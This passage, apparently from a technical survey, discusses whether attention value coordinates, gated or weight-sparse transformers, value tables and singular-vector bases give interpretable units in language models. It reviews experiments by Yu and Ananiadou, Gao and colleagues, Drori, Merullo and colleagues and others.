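The original and rotated heads compute the same function, but the original seems to contain two equally important neurons, and the rotated head one important neuron and one useless one. Zeroing coordinate 1 removes half of the contribution in the original head and none in the rotated head.

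A rotation can also make two neurons seem to oppose each other. If the value vector is (1, 0) and the answer direction is (0, 1), the head doesn't affect the answer and both contributions are zero. After the same rotation, the contributions are −0.5 and 0.5. A researcher might conclude that one neuron suppresses the answer and the other promotes it.

Such cancellation seems to be common in real models. For questions about languages in Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou found that the scores of all attention neurons add up to 6.7, while the positive scores alone add up to 30.5, so the negative scores must add up to about −23.8. The top 200 neurons add up to 5.0, which is close to the total for all neurons but only about a sixth of the positive total. How much the contributions cancel depends on the axes, so the closeness of the two totals doesn't show that the top 200 neurons produce most of the effect.

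For a single text, the number of important coordinates, or "neurons", in a head is almost entirely arbitrary. If we rotate the value space so that the first axis points along the result vector, the first coordinate carries the head's whole contribution. We can also always find a rotation that divides the contribution equally among all 64 coordinates.

This makes it hard to compare the numbers of important units in attention and MLP layers. The architecture fixes the axes of the MLP neurons, so the number of important ones is a property of the model's function. The number of value coordinates above a threshold is not, because we could rotate their axes without changing the model's behaviour. If the safety neurons in attention layers include value coordinates, their share of the total depends partly on the choice of axes.

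Results from many texts constrain the axes more. Result vectors point in different directions for different texts, so a fixed rotation can put each text's whole contribution on one coordinate only if every vector lies along one of the chosen axes. Yu and Ananiadou found that in Llama-7B, about 14 per cent of the top 300 neurons, counting both attention and MLP neurons, were in the top 300 for more than half of the sentences with the same type of answer. A head that writes in similar directions each time will have recurring coordinates in most bases, so this recurrence isn't evidence for special axes.

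### What stays the same after a rotation

Many of the findings do hold in every basis:

| Quantity | After a rotation |
|---|---|
| A head's total contribution to an answer | unchanged |
| The OV matrix's score for a pair of tokens | unchanged |
| The subspace that a head reads from or writes to | unchanged |
| The effect of subtracting a fixed matrix $w_k u_k^{\top}$ from the OV matrix | unchanged |
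| The importance and rank of coordinate 17 | can change |
| The number of coordinates above a threshold | can change |
| The top vocabulary items for coordinate 17 | can change |

Zeroing a coordinate subtracts its matrix $w_k u_k^{\top}$ from the OV matrix. We can make the same subtraction in a rotated head, although it then usually involves several coordinates. Yu and Ananiadou's interventions therefore identify parts of the OV matrices that matter for the answers, whatever the basis. They don't show that the model is divided into these parts, because an OV matrix can be written as a sum of 64 such matrices in infinitely many ways.

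Several methods avoid the problem by working with whole heads. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) multiplies each head's result vector by that head's part of the output matrix to get the head's total contribution. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes projecting the OV matrix onto the vocabulary to score how strongly a head promotes each output token for each source token. With a similar method, Dar and colleagues found that head 7 in layer 21 of GPT-2 medium links fragments to names, such as "Hug" to "Hughes" and "Marsh" to "Marshall".

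*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) instead looks at the subspace that a head's weights span. If the columns of $W$ span this subspace, the matrix that projects onto it is

$$P = W(W^{\top}W)^{-1}W^{\top}.$$

Replacing $W$ with $WM$ leaves $P$ unchanged for any invertible $M$. The paper projects the vocabulary onto each head's subspace and lists the tokens with the longest projections, so it can describe what a head reads or writes without naming any coordinates.

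Yu and Ananiadou's own results are also clearer for heads. They zeroed the top one per cent of heads for each type of answer (seven heads in GPT2-large and ten in Llama-7B). The probability of the right answer fell by 53.3 per cent in GPT2-large and 48.2 per cent in Llama-7B, compared with 9.5 and 8.7 per cent for unrelated types of answer. This is better evidence that attention layers store particular kinds of knowledge, because the test doesn't involve MLP neurons or the choice of value coordinates.

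Yu and Ananiadou also traced which earlier MLP neurons feed the important value coordinates, by comparing each MLP neuron's output with the coordinates' subkeys. Zeroing the top 1,000 of these MLP neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 95 per cent in both models. A version of this method could avoid choosing coordinates. If $f$ is an MLP neuron's output and $g$ is the direction that raises the answer, then summing over all coordinates of a head gives

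$$\sum_k (g \cdot w_k)(u_k \cdot f) = g^{\top} W_O W_V f,$$

which is the same in every basis. If the sum includes only the top 200 coordinates, it again depends on the axes.

Even whole heads aren't always readable. In an informal experiment, researchers trained a one-layer, attention-only transformer with three heads to memorize which of five tokens follows each pair of tokens, to see whether each head would memorize its own share of the pairs. In some runs one head seemed responsible for a group of pairs, in others two heads shared it, and in others the researchers couldn't identify any pattern. Training the heads one after another, which should encourage such a division, worked less well than training them together. The model is far too small to tell us much about language models, and the experiment tested the split into heads, not the coordinates inside them. But the architecture fixes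 that split, so this is another case in which well-defined units need not have separate meanings.

### Testing the coordinates against rotated ones

None of the main studies seems to have used a random-rotation control. Yu and Ananiadou compared the selected neurons with random ones, as did Zhao and colleagues, while Kavuri and colleagues compared their selection method with other methods. The comparison with random neurons shows that the selection method works, but not that the original axes are better than others, because in any basis the coordinates with the largest contributions will usually matter more than coordinates chosen at random.

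Yu and Ananiadou's experiment would be easy to repeat with a rotation control:

1. Apply a different random rotation to the value space of each head and undo it in the output matrix. Check that the model's predictions stay the same.
2. Select the top 200 attention neurons for each sentence in the rotated model, using the same importance score.
3. Zero these neurons, leave the MLP neurons alone, and measure how much the probability of the right answer falls.
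4. Repeat this with many rotations and compare the results with those for the original coordinates.

If the original coordinates caused a clearly larger fall than the rotated ones, the contributions would be more concentrated on the original axes than chance predicts. Training would then have favoured these axes, perhaps because of Adam. If the falls were about the same, the experiment would still show that a small part of the attention layers' output matters for each answer, but it would give no reason to describe that part in the original coordinates.

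The coordinates' readability needs a separate comparison. A researcher could mix the lists of top vocabulary items for original and rotated coordinates from the same heads and ask people to rate them without knowing which are which. If the rotated coordinates of head 12 in layer 23 of Llama-7B also gave clear lists of countries and languages, the meaning would belong to the head as a whole and not to coordinate 70.

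## Can a transformer be built with meaningful value coordinates?

Several changes to the attention head give value vectors axes as definite as those of MLP neurons. The simplest adds one learned matrix per head. But definite axes don't guarantee meaningful coordinates. The best examples of readable coordinates come from small models that OpenAI trained with nearly all weights at zero.

### A gate for every coordinate

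A gate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a network computes from its input and uses to multiply another number. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants of attention. The best one gives each entry of a head's result vector its own gate:

$$\mathrm{output}_i = W_O\,(g_i \odot r_i), \qquad g_i = \sigma(W_g x_i).$$

Here $W_g$ is a new learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The gates depend on the receiving token, so each token can let through some of the quantities the head brings and block others.

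With gates, rotating the value space changes the output of the two-dimensional head from the symmetry proof. The head's result vector was (0.75, 0.25), and gates of 0.9 and 0.1 turn it into (0.675, 0.025). If we first rotate the value space by 45 degrees, the result vector becomes (0.354, 0.707), and the same gates turn it into (0.318, 0.071). Rotating back gives (0.275, −0.175) instead of (0.675, 0.025).

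Even if the gates can change along with the axes, $M$ can only reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a nonzero number. Suppose that on some text the original head opens only gate $k$. It then reads only coordinate $k$ and writes only along column $k$ of $W_O$. To match it, the edited head must also have exactly one open gate, and the coordinate behind that gate must be a multiple of the original coordinate $k$. The same argument applies to every $k$. Sigmoid gates never close completely, but the conclusion still holds if the gates vary independently enough and $W_O$ has full rank. The linear branch of a gated MLP allows the same changes, and in both cases the sign of each coordinate is arbitrary.

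The gate also fixes the zero point of the value vectors, which is arbitrary in an ordinary head with an output bias. With the gate, adding a constant vector $c$ to every value vector changes the output by $W_O(g_i \odot c)$, which varies from token to token, so a constant bias can't cancel it.

With a gate on each coordinate, it helps the model to learn features that line up with the axes. Suppose a head carries the number and gender of a noun. A later verb needs only the number, while a pronoun needs both. If each property has its own coordinate, the model can close the gate for gender at the verb. It can't block gender completely without also blocking number if both properties are spread evenly over two coordinates.

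Qiu and colleagues also tried gating the value vectors before attention averages them. Each gate then depends on the source token, just as an MLP neuron's gate depends on the token the MLP is processing. Each value coordinate is in effect a gated neuron, and attention averages its activations over the text.

### What other changes do to the axes

Qiu and colleagues tested these changes in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. They trained each model on 400 billion tokens. The last column of the table lists the edits to value space that the other weights can undo, as derived from the symmetry argument.

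| Change to the head | Perplexity | Remaining freedom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | any invertible matrix |
| SiLU applied to each result coordinate | 5.975 | reordering |
| Fixed learned factor for each coordinate | 5.917 | any invertible matrix |
| Linear function of the receiving token added to the result | 5.882 | any invertible matrix |
| RMS normalization of each head's result | 5.847 | rotations, reflections and one common factor |
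| Gate for each value coordinate, before averaging | 5.820 | reordering and rescaling |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | any invertible matrix |
| Gate for each result coordinate | 5.761 | reordering and rescaling |

With one gate per head, a single number $s$ multiplies every entry. The edited head writes $W_O M^{-1}(sMr) = sW_O r$, the same output as before the edit, so $M$ can still be any invertible matrix. A fixed factor for each coordinate also leaves the axes arbitrary, because we can multiply the factors into $W_O$ and then apply $M$ as before. Multiplying by constants is a linear operation, so the improvement from fixed factors must have a cause other than the added nonlinearity that Qiu and colleagues suggest, such as a change in how the model trains.

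RMS normalization does add nonlinearity. It divides the result vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale:

$$\mathrm{output} = W_O\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac{r}{\mathrm{rms}(r)}.$$

We can also multiply the learned scales $\gamma$ into $W_O$, so they don't single out the coordinates. The division only rescales $r$ according to its length, which rotations and reflections preserve, so we can still rotate or reflect $r$ and undo the change in $W_O$. A matrix that stretches some directions more than others would change the length by different factors for different inputs, and no fixed output matrix could correct this.

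Training could still favour some axes in a normalized head, because each value coordinate has its own scale. Kaul and colleagues found that separate scales for each coordinate contribute to outliers in the residual stream.

Lower perplexity therefore doesn't require preferred axes. In these models, one gate per head gave 88 per cent of the improvement from separate gates for each coordinate, with 1.6 million extra parameters instead of 201 million. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, it gave only about 38 per cent of the improvement, although it scored higher on a test of general knowledge. A developer might reasonably choose either version, so we can't tell whether a model's value coordinates are arbitrary just from knowing that it uses gated attention.

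When all heads in a layer share the same 128 gates, we can rescale each head's coordinates separately, but any reordering must be the same in every head. Coordinate 17, for example, then has the same gate throughout the layer, although the heads can still use it for different things. This version reached a perplexity of 5.801.

The separate gates are mostly close to zero, with an average of 0.116. They reduce the average size of a result coordinate from 0.71 to 0.05. To check whether the gates shrink all coordinates equally, Qiu and colleagues multiplied the ungated coordinates by the average gate. This left fewer coordinates near zero than the real gates did, so the gates suppress some coordinates much more than others.

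That is encouraging, because a coordinate that behaves like a readable neuron should be inactive most of the time. But the average was also low, at 0.172, in the model with one gate per head, so much of the effect may come from switching off whole heads. Attention weights have to sum to one, so an ordinary head with nothing useful to move often attends to the first token, which is called an attention sink. The gate seems to replace this behaviour, since the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent with separate gates.

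Qiu and colleagues studied the gates in aggregate and didn't examine what individual coordinates respond to. A researcher could find out by reading the texts on which single entries of $g_i \odot r_i$ are largest, using randomly rotated vectors as a control.

### Training with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the whole network favour its axes by limiting the number of nonzero weights. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code, typically with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Training works as follows:

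1. Take an ordinary step with AdamW, using gradients for all weights, including those at zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest magnitudes and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries.
3. Start with dense matrices and lower this fraction gradually over the first half of training.

The gradients cover all weights, so a weight at zero can become nonzero again if its update is large enough. Gao and colleagues also keep at least four nonzero weights in each neuron and attention channel, so that fewer of them become useless.

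A limit on nonzero weights favours some axes because rotating a sparse matrix usually makes more of its entries nonzero. Suppose one value coordinate reads from residual stream coordinate 5 and another from coordinate 9, with one weight each. Rotating the two value coordinates by 45 degrees makes each read from both 5 and 9, which raises the number of nonzero weights from two to four. The increase grows quickly with more coordinates. If each of 16 value coordinates reads from four residual coordinates of its own, $W_V$ has 64 nonzero weights. After a typical rotation, each value coordinate reads from all 64 residual coordinates, so $W_V$ has 1,024 nonzero weights.

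The rotated head would compute the same function, but it would exceed the limit on nonzero weights. Reordering or rescaling the value coordinates stays within the limit because it never turns a zero into a nonzero weight. Two value coordinates that read from the same places and write to the same places can also be mixed without adding nonzero weights to either matrix. The limit therefore strongly favors particular axes in most cases, while a separate gate for each coordinate rules out mixing altogether.

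AbsTopK is a second, stricter source of preferred axes in these models. Gao and colleagues apply this function to the queries, keys, values, MLP activations, and the inputs and outputs of each layer. It usually keeps the quarter of the entries with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps one of two entries, it turns (0.9, 0.6) into (0.9, 0). If we instead rotate the vector by 45 degrees, apply AbsTopK, and rotate the result back, we get (0.75, 0.75). We can reorder the entries, flip their signs, or multiply them all by a common factor without changing which ones AbsTopK keeps, but rescaling a single entry can change which are largest.

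We therefore can't attribute readable value coordinates in these models to sparse weights alone. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity improves the trade-off between capability and circuit size, while too much makes it worse. This doesn't show how much weight sparsity and activation sparsity each contribute to making value vectors readable. Head size may matter too. Most of their models use only 16 value dimensions per head, which they believe makes heads easier to read, though they call the evidence anecdotal.

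Making attention patterns sparse wouldn't help fix the axes. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains models so that their heads use far fewer connections between tokens. This changes $A$ in the symmetry proof, which holds for any $A$. Sparsity could still make result vectors easier to study, because a head that attends to one token passes on that token's value vector without averaging it with others.

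### How much smaller the circuits are

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations of a Python snippet. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that still performed well by learning which units to keep and fixing every other unit at its average activation. The units include MLP neurons, individual coordinates of queries, keys and values, and the residual stream coordinates that a layer reads from or writes to. Each nonzero weight between two remaining units counts as a connection.

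Circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits in a dense model with the same overall loss. The sparse model performed much worse on a task when the circuit for that task was removed and everything else was kept, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Counting connections somewhat favours sparse models. In a dense model, nearly every possible connection between the remaining units exists, so a dense circuit has more connections than a sparse one with the same number of units. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on short English stories, counting units instead. Sparse models needed smaller circuits than a dense one for two tasks involving pronouns. For a third task, recognizing questions, only two of the sparse models needed smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Sparse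 models can therefore have an advantage even when units are counted, but it depends on the task.

### Value coordinates that carry a meaning

Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. All three contain value coordinates, which they call value channels.

The first circuit predicts whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. At the opening mark, one neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron for its key, so it attends from the end of the string to the opening mark. The head's value coordinate 0 reads from the second neuron, so the sign of this coordinate in the result vector shows which mark opened the string. The head's output then raises the score of the matching closing mark.

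The circuit has 12 units and nine connections. The two neurons, the key and query coordinate, and the value coordinate have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the circuit's nine. Because there are so few, a researcher can look up nearly everything that value coordinate 0 reads and writes, whereas a value coordinate in GPT-2 small reads from all 768 residual stream coordinates.

The second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It works in three steps:

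1. An opening bracket writes to three coordinates of the residual stream. Value coordinate 12 of head 125 adds them up, so it is active at every opening bracket.
2. Head 125 attends almost equally to all tokens. Its result is therefore the average of this coordinate over the text, which the circuit uses as a measure of nesting depth.
3. A head in a later layer turns this measure into a decision. It uses the depth as a query, and its softmax acts as a threshold, so it predicts two closing brackets only if the depth is large enough.

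Because the head takes an average, Gao and colleagues could predict how to fool the model. Suppose value coordinate 12 is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Over ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. A stray opening bracket in a comment before the flat list raises its average to about 0.2, and lengthening the nested list to 40 tokens lowers its average to 0.05. The model should then predict two closing brackets for the flat list and one for the nested list.

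Both attacks worked. The long list also worked on the full model before pruning and on dense models of similar capability. This is the best evidence that a value coordinate in these models has a meaning that matters to the model's behavior, since the reading of coordinate 12 predicted mistakes that nobody had used to find the circuit. The result on dense models suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way, but it doesn't show that any of them uses a single value coordinate to do so.

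The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` contains a set or a string. When the code assigns a value to the variable, a head in layer 4 uses value coordinate 8 to copy the variable's name to the token for the empty set or the empty string. When a later prediction depends on the type, a head in layer 6 attends to the token that carries this name and copies the type from it. The two heads use three value coordinates in total, but Gao and colleagues describe only coordinate 8 individually. They call the circuit partially interpretable.

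### How far to trust the circuits

Gao and colleagues chose these circuits because they looked simple, so the circuits are weak evidence of how many value coordinates are readable. They also checked the units of the quotation mark circuit on ordinary training text, where some had a single meaning and others didn't. Circuits for harder tasks often spread a concept over several units that also do other things, though less than in dense models.

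The bracket circuit is also less self-contained than the three steps make it seem. Its six main units have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention coordinates and 48 neurons that seemed to repeat or amplify the same signal, and they rescaled two of the remaining units to compensate. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

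Drori found readable value coordinates in models of English too. One was negative on male names, and another was positive on words such as "why" and "do" and negative on pronouns. But these readings come from pruned models, and Drori shows that pruning can produce circuits that look convincing and don't match the original model:

- Drori asked for a circuit that predicts "is" after male names and "when" after female names, which makes no sense as a language task. Pruning found one with about 30 units and more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about ten units for a similar loss on the normal pronoun task.
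- One unit was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original.
- In the original model, a head attended strongly to a person's name. In the pruned model, it attended to all tokens equally, and worked only because its value coordinates were nearly zero on everything except names.
- Drori pruned a model on sentences in which two people had different genders. The original model also handled most sentences with two people of the same gender, but many of the pruned circuits failed on nearly all of them.

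The third case is a particular problem for value coordinates. If pruning removes a head's queries and keys, the remaining value coordinates have to pick out the right tokens without help from attention. Pruning may therefore select unusually readable coordinates, or make them look more important than they are.

Drori blames the pruning method and does not conclude whether sparse training is promising. The criticism may apply less strongly to Gao and colleagues' circuits. Drori set removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with average activations. Drori suspects that using averages gives more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues also checked their descriptions by changing activations, and the long-list attack succeeded on the unpruned model.

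In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without using task circuits. They removed one weight at a time and asked a language model to write a rule for where in the text the removal changed predictions. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, the rule had to account for at least three quarters of the weight's effect while covering no more than half of the text. They also checked that the text outside the rule accounted for no more than a quarter of the effect.

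| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model of stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the share of readable weights about sixfold, but most of the remaining weights still had no reliable description. The study also covered only MLP weights, where dense models already have a privileged basis. Testing $W_V$ would be more informative here. Each of its weights connects one residual stream coordinate to one value coordinate, and in a dense model we could rotate the value space and repeat the test.

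### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same capability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and they can't efficiently skip zeros scattered through those blocks. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to reach the capabilities of leading models.

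Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to interpret. But Gao and colleagues couldn't yet go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this limit and the cost of training as open problems. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside, but that the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

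To learn about existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected them with "bridges". Before each attention and MLP layer, a bridge translates one model's residual stream into the other's. The training rewards good predictions even when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

In the sparse model, they then changed a single residual stream coordinate that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single mark rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The bridges connect only residual streams, so they don't show how a dense head represents the kind of quotation mark in its value space. The sparse model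 might use one value coordinate for this information while the dense model spreads it over several heads.

### Value vectors that depend only on the token

Another change, computing value vectors in deep layers from the token alone, makes them easier to study but does not fix their axes. In an ordinary model, a head in a deep layer computes its value vectors from a residual stream that already contains information about the surrounding text. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that small models do slightly better if value vectors in the last third of the layers depend only on the token itself, while queries and keys still use the context.

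The table shows results for a 12-layer model with 135 million parameters. The loss is in bits per byte, and lower is better.

| Source of the value vectors | Loss |
|---|---|
| Residual stream in every layer | 0.854 |
| First layer's value vectors, reused in every layer | 0.872 |
| First layer's value vectors, reused in the last four layers | 0.849 |
| Token embedding in the last four layers | 0.845 |
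| Token embedding and residual stream in the last four layers | 0.845 |

The two variants with token embeddings also multiply the value vectors by a learned factor for each layer. This factor doesn't explain the improvement, because adding it to ordinary value vectors raised the loss to 0.858. The second row suggests that early layers need context in their values. In the late layers, adding the residual stream back makes no difference to the loss once the model has the token embedding.

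The final design, called Bank of Values, replaces $W_V$ in these layers with a table of value vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. In a model with 780 million parameters, it lowered the loss from 0.722 to 0.714 and raised the average score on 21 benchmarks from 0.260 to 0.272, for the same amount of computation. After longer training on 100 billion tokens, it was ahead on 16 of the 21 benchmarks. These gains are small, and He and colleagues haven't tested larger models.

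With the table, a researcher doesn't have to search through text for examples that activate a value coordinate. The coordinate has only one value per vocabulary item, so sorting the vocabulary by that value shows everything it responds to. The result vector is an average of known vectors, and only the attention weights depend on the context. But such a coordinate can't represent anything that depends on context, such as whether "bank" refers to a river or to money.

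The axes are still arbitrary, because the edit from the symmetry proof works on the table just as it does on $W_V$. But the edit changes the sorted lists. A list that starts with French words could become a mix of French words and legal terms.

He and colleagues' training setup could nevertheless favour some axes. They used Muon for the ordinary weight matrices but AdamW for the value table, and of the two, only AdamW can by itself favour particular value axes. They also trained a version that computes the same kind of value vector from the token embedding with a matrix $W_V$, which Muon updates. Comparing the kurtosis of the value vectors in the two models, with random rotations as a control, would be an easy first test of whether Adam favours particular axes in value space.

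A value table could also be used with a separate gate for each result coordinate. Only the order, scale and sign of the coordinates could then change without changing what the model computes. A researcher could therefore list the vocabulary items with the highest and lowest values on a coordinate without worrying that a rotation would give a different list.

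## Do singular vectors give a better basis for a head?

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a head's OV matrix into pairs of reading and writing directions and ranks them by strength. This gives value space a basis that depends only on what the head computes, not on how the model stores its weights. Researchers have found singular directions with clear roles in several models, but they have much less evidence that most singular directions of OV matrices match single features.

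### How the decomposition works

For a head in GPT-2 small, the SVD writes the OV matrix as

$$W_O W_V = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, b_k a_k^{\top}.$$

For an input $x$, the head takes the dot product of $x$ with the reading direction $a_k$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $b_k$. All the directions have length 1. The reading directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the writing directions.

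Infinitely many sums of this form give the same OV matrix, but if the singular values are all different, only one has $a_k$ that are perpendicular to each other and $b_k$ that are too. The signs can still vary, because reversing both $a_k$ and $b_k$ leaves the sum the same. The edit $M$ from the symmetry proof doesn't change the OV matrix, so it can't change the singular vectors either.

For example, we can edit a head with two value dimensions using the matrix $M$ that adds the second coordinate to the first.

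| | Original head | Edited head |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 reads along | (2, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Coordinate 1 writes along | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Coordinate 2 reads along | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Coordinate 2 writes along | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| OV matrix, row by row | (2, 1), (1, 2) | (2, 1), (1, 2) |
| Singular direction of strength 3 | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.707, 0.707) |
| Singular direction of strength 1 | (0.707, −0.707) | (0.707, −0.707) |

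For the input (1, 0), the stronger direction contributes (1.5, 1.5) and the weaker one (0.5, −0.5), which add up to the head's output of (2, 1). This head reads and writes along the same directions, but most heads don't.

We can store a head in its singular basis by making row $k$ of $W_V$ equal to $\sqrt{\sigma_k}\,a_k^{\top}$ and column $k$ of $W_O$ equal to $\sqrt{\sigma_k}\,b_k$. Value coordinate $k$ then corresponds to singular direction $k$. The row and column have equal lengths, as in the balanced state that weight decay favours. If a trained head is already balanced, rotating its value coordinates is enough to reach this basis.

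### Reading the directions through the vocabulary

In an informal 2022 study, researchers tried this basis on GPT-2 medium. They projected each writing direction onto the vocabulary and listed the tokens with the highest scores. In head 10 of layer 22, one direction gave words about writing, and others gave words about recordings, newspapers and social media. The strongest direction of a head usually gave only very common words. The two ends of a direction could also have different meanings, such as fire and ice in head 3 of the same layer.

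Deleting the fire direction made the model much less likely to predict "fire" where the word fit the context, and deleting other directions of the head had less effect. But deleting a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

As a control, the researchers decomposed random Gaussian matrices, which gave no readable lists. This shows that training gives heads a structure, but not that singular vectors are the best way to describe it, since random mixtures of a head's writing directions might also give readable lists. The study counted readable directions only in MLP weight matrices, not in attention heads. In the MLP matrices, a language model found a theme in about 70 to 80 per cent of the 30 strongest directions.

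Later researchers have used the method to examine heads they already considered important. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), for example, applies it to heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B that earlier work had linked to factual recall.

### Signals between heads

Vocabulary lists don't show whether later layers use a direction. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested this in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For example, after "Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna gave a ball to", the model should predict "Tom". Earlier work had found a head that detects repeated names, a "mover head" that copies a name to the end, and four "inhibition heads" that use the first head's output to make the mover head attend less to the repeated name.

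To measure how strongly an earlier matrix $W_1$ feeds into a later matrix $W_2$, Merullo and colleagues used the composition score of Elhage and colleagues,

$$\frac{\|W_2 W_1\|}{\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For whole heads, this score was very noisy. Pairs that were known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

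Replacing $W_1$ with one singular component, $\sigma_k b_k a_k^{\top}$, at a time gave a much clearer result. In one inhibition head, a single component scored five standard deviations above the average of the head's components. If the mover head read only one direction of this head's output, the best of 64 random axes would score about three standard deviations above the average, and a perfectly aligned axis would score just under eight. The singular basis therefore seems to isolate this signal better than a random basis would, at least in this head.

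Merullo and colleagues then removed individual components by setting their singular values to zero. They measured how much more attention the mover head gave to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the highest-scoring component of one inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, but it had little effect for one of the four heads.

They also replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a multiple of one writing direction. Changing the multiple moved the mover head's attention between the first and second name, regardless of which names the text contained. So the direction represents a name's position rather than the name itself. Other components of the head didn't have this effect.

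Longer lists needed more directions. When the model had to find the item missing from a repeated list, the researchers set three components from two heads to values that suited the correct position. With three items, this raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent. Because the researchers used the correct answer to set these values, the result shows that the directions control the model's choice, but not that the model could have found the answer without help.

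These experiments are the best evidence that some singular directions of OV matrices are natural units, but they cover only a few heads whose roles researchers already knew. The same method didn't find a similar channel between heads that attend to the previous token and heads that continue repeated sequences.

### Several computations in one head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, asked how few singular directions GPT-2 small needs for a task. They decomposed the query-key and OV matrices of every head and both MLP matrices. To include biases, they appended a constant 1 to each input, which raises the rank of a head's OV matrix from 64 to 65. They then trained a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each direction. The training rewarded predictions close to the original model's and penalized directions left on. Switching off a direction in an OV or MLP matrix replaces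 its activation with the one from a similar prompt that has a different answer.

Besides indirect object identification, they tested a task where the model has to choose the right gendered pronoun and a "greater than" task where it has to continue a text with a larger number.

| Task | Directions kept | Agreement with the full model's prediction | Accuracy, compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
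| Indirect object | 8.7% | 77% | 70%, compared with 79% |
| Gendered pronoun | 3.2% | 86% | 75%, compared with 77% |
| Greater than | 4.8% | 33% | not reported |

The masks worked well for pronouns but preserved few of the exact predictions in the greater-than task. They did better than keeping random directions or those with the largest singular values, so the strongest directions aren't always the most relevant. Because the figures combine attention and MLP matrices, they don't show how many OV directions a task needs.

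Ahmad and colleagues also examined a head that copies names and found directions with different roles. One separated names from words for actions such as "went" and "gave". Another responded to names, often more strongly at the first mention, and a third responded almost only to the first token of the text. These directions belong to the query-key matrix, so they show that several criteria combine to determine where the head attends, but not that the head moves several kinds of information.

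Evidence for separate meanings in OV matrices comes from CLIP, a model that links images and text. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) describes each writing direction in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder as a combination of a few text concepts. One direction combines concepts such as "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", and another combines concepts involving pairs, such as "two girls" and "comedy duos".

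The researchers used these descriptions to edit the model. In a test with birds on misleading backgrounds, a language model picked out the directions related to backgrounds, and the researchers set those directions' singular values to zero.

| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Remove random singular directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Remove whole heads chosen from their activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
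| Remove background-related singular directions | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The descriptions were accurate enough to find directions that mattered. But removing whole heads worked nearly as well, so most of the improvement didn't depend on dividing heads into singular directions. The random edits removed other singular directions rather than directions from a rotated basis, so they don't test whether the singular vectors are a better basis than a rotated one.

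### Automatic explanations

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, treat a head as a channel whose singular vectors determine what passes through. The query-key directions determine how much attention one token gives another. If $h$ is the hidden state at the source token, the length of the vector that the OV matrix produces from it is

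$$\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,(a_k \cdot h)^2}.$$

The formula is this simple because the writing directions are at right angles, so their contributions don't cancel.

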